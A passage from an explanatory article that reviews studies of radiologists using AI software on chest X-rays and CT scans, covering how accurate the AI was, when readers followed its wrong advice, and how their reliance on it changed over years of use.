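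Yu and colleagues also tried to predict which radiologists the AI would help. They first split 136 radiologists into halves by the AI's actual effect on them. The AI reduced error by an average of 0.47 points in one half and increased it by 0.36 in the other. They then split the same radiologists by the effect predicted from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. Average error fell by 0.07 points in the group with the higher predicted benefit and by 0.09 in the other. These characteristics therefore did almost nothing to identify whom the AI would help, although the intervals around the averages are wide enough to allow a modest difference between the groups.

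Because this measure combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad, it can't show whether experience protects radiologists from wrong advice. How well radiologists know their own accuracy may be a better predictor. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more realistic beliefs about their accuracy gained more from AI.

### A more accurate AI and a less accurate one

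RSNA's *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023) describes how researchers at Seoul National University tested whether readers adjust to the quality of the software. Twenty chest radiologists and 10 residents first read 120 X-rays, 60 of them from patients with lung cancer, without AI. In a second session, half of the readers used an AI trained on the full data set and the other half used a version trained on a tenth of it. None of the readers knew there were two versions.

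Judging from the published accuracy figures, the better AI misread about 14 of the 120 images (12%) and the weaker one about 28 (23%). These error rates are close to those in the planted-error experiments. Of the better AI's 14 errors, 11 were on the 18 hardest images and none were on the 82 easiest. Readers would probably have misread many of those hard images anyway, so the AI's errors could turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones.

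With the better AI, readers found 63% of the cancerous nodules, up from 53%, and specificity rose from 88% to 94%. With the weaker AI, neither figure improved. *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (Morton, 2023) reports that readers changed their answers after 67% of the better AI's suggestions and 59% of the weaker one's. These percentages presumably count only cases where the AI contradicted the reader, since readers are unlikely to have changed most of their answers.

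Neither RSNA nor Morton reports how often readers changed a correct answer to a wrong one. However, readers often changed their answers to match the weaker AI without becoming more accurate, so about as many changes must have been for the worse as for the better.

One chest radiologist with 17 years of experience correctly marked a mass in the upper right lung as cancer, then changed the reading to normal when the weaker AI called the image normal. CT and pathology confirmed a 3-centimetre cancer. Another radiologist, with 16 years of experience, missed a 6.8-centimetre cancer until the better AI marked it. The first case shows that an unplanned error can mislead a very experienced radiologist, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

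The lead researcher, Chang Min Park, attributes the difference between 67% and 59% to greater trust in the better AI. That would be consistent with readers relying on AI reasonably. But readers may also have followed the better AI more often because its suggestions were more often right and a second look at the X-ray confirmed them. Separating these explanations would require comparing how often each group followed wrong suggestions on the same images.

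Morton reports that neither expertise nor attitudes to AI significantly affected readers' accuracy with AI. That agrees with Yu and colleagues, but 30 readers are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Commercial tools and consecutive patients

Most of these experiments used a far higher proportion of images with disease than a hospital would see. Lemke and colleagues avoided this in a 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich, described in EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. They included 1,200 consecutive patients, so the diseases and the software's errors were about as common as in that hospital's practice. Five radiologists with one to six years of experience read the cases once without AI and once with each of four commercial tools, with 14 days between sessions.

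None of the tools consistently improved accuracy. For nodules and for fluid around the lungs, several combinations of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because false positives increased. Three of the five radiologists became 6 to 17 seconds faster per case, and four became more confident.

The rise in false positives suggests that false alarms can mislead radiologists even when nobody has planted them. But the rise may overstate the harm, because the reference standard was the final clinical report, supplemented by CT where available. If a tool correctly marked a small nodule that the report had missed, and the patient had no CT, a radiologist who agreed with the tool would be counted as wrong. It's also unclear from EMJ's account whether the extra false positives were on the same images as the tools' false alarms. Radiologists could instead have become readier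 to report disease in general.

Other studies have found that AI improves accuracy on average. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* reports that eight readers were more accurate on 35 bedside chest X-rays when AI supported a structured report, and that novices gained most. Health Imaging's *AI spots missed findings on chest X-rays, aiding nonradiologists in emergency setting* describes a German study of an emergency unit in which non-radiologists also made more accurate primary diagnoses with AI. Readers in these studies may still have relied too much on the AI, because correct advice can help more than wrong advice harms.

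In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax on supine chest*, six intensive care physicians read X-rays of patients lying flat. They recorded a diagnosis for each image, then saw the software's heat map and recorded a final one. This order makes it possible to count the harm separately, by identifying every correct answer that physicians changed to a wrong one after seeing a working AI's heat map. It may also understate the harm, because physicians who have already recorded an answer might defend it.

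### Five years of use in a hospital system

Experiments lasting a few hours can't show how physicians use the software once they know it well. The longest record comes from CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans at an American hospital system that introduced AI to detect these clots at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the front of the queue and displayed an orange alert with a heat map.

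Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate stabilised. They overruled 2–3% of its negative results throughout. Most patients with negative results presumably had no clot, so a radiologist who ignored the AI would usually have agreed with it, and the low rate doesn't show that radiologists deferred to it.

The fall in the rejection rate from 30% to 12% could reflect learning or over-reliance. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans, and 85 of the patients have a clot. Radiologists who reject 30 flags must be rejecting at least 15 real clots. If they learn to recognise the AI's false alarms, they might later reject 12 flags, all of them false, and accept only 3 false alarms. But if they stop looking closely and reject 12 flags at random, they reject about 2 false alarms and accept the other 13.

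The radiologists could have learned from later scans, from patients' progress or from looking again at the flagged artery. They also read nearly twice as many of these scans per month as before, which gave them more practice but perhaps less time to question each alert. Changes to the software's display could have contributed too. Death rates stayed about the same after the AI was introduced. But because radiologists and the AI agreed on most scans, even a real increase in accepted errors might not affect deaths noticeably.

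Radiologists who paid moderate attention to the alerts agreed with the AI most often. Those who moved their pointer over about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of positive results, while those who did so for 8% or 45% accepted about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the 8% group bypassed the AI and the 45% group checked it more actively. If so, low agreement can come from either ignoring the software or scrutinising it. After years of use, some radiologists still rejected half of the positive results, while others accepted nearly all. Experience showed no clear relationship with agreement.

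Follow-up scans offer some evidence of who was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. Where a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not detected, radiologist and AI agreed that there was no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. Patients who return for another scan are also unlikely to be typical.

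The CT results may not carry over to chest X-rays. On the CT scans, injected dye makes the arteries white and a clot appears as a dark gap, so a radiologist can check an alert by looking at the marked artery. A shadow on a chest X-ray often stays ambiguous however long the physician looks at it. Physicians reading X-rays may therefore find it harder to learn which alerts are false. If they come to reject fewer alerts, over-reliance would be a more likely explanation than it is for CT.
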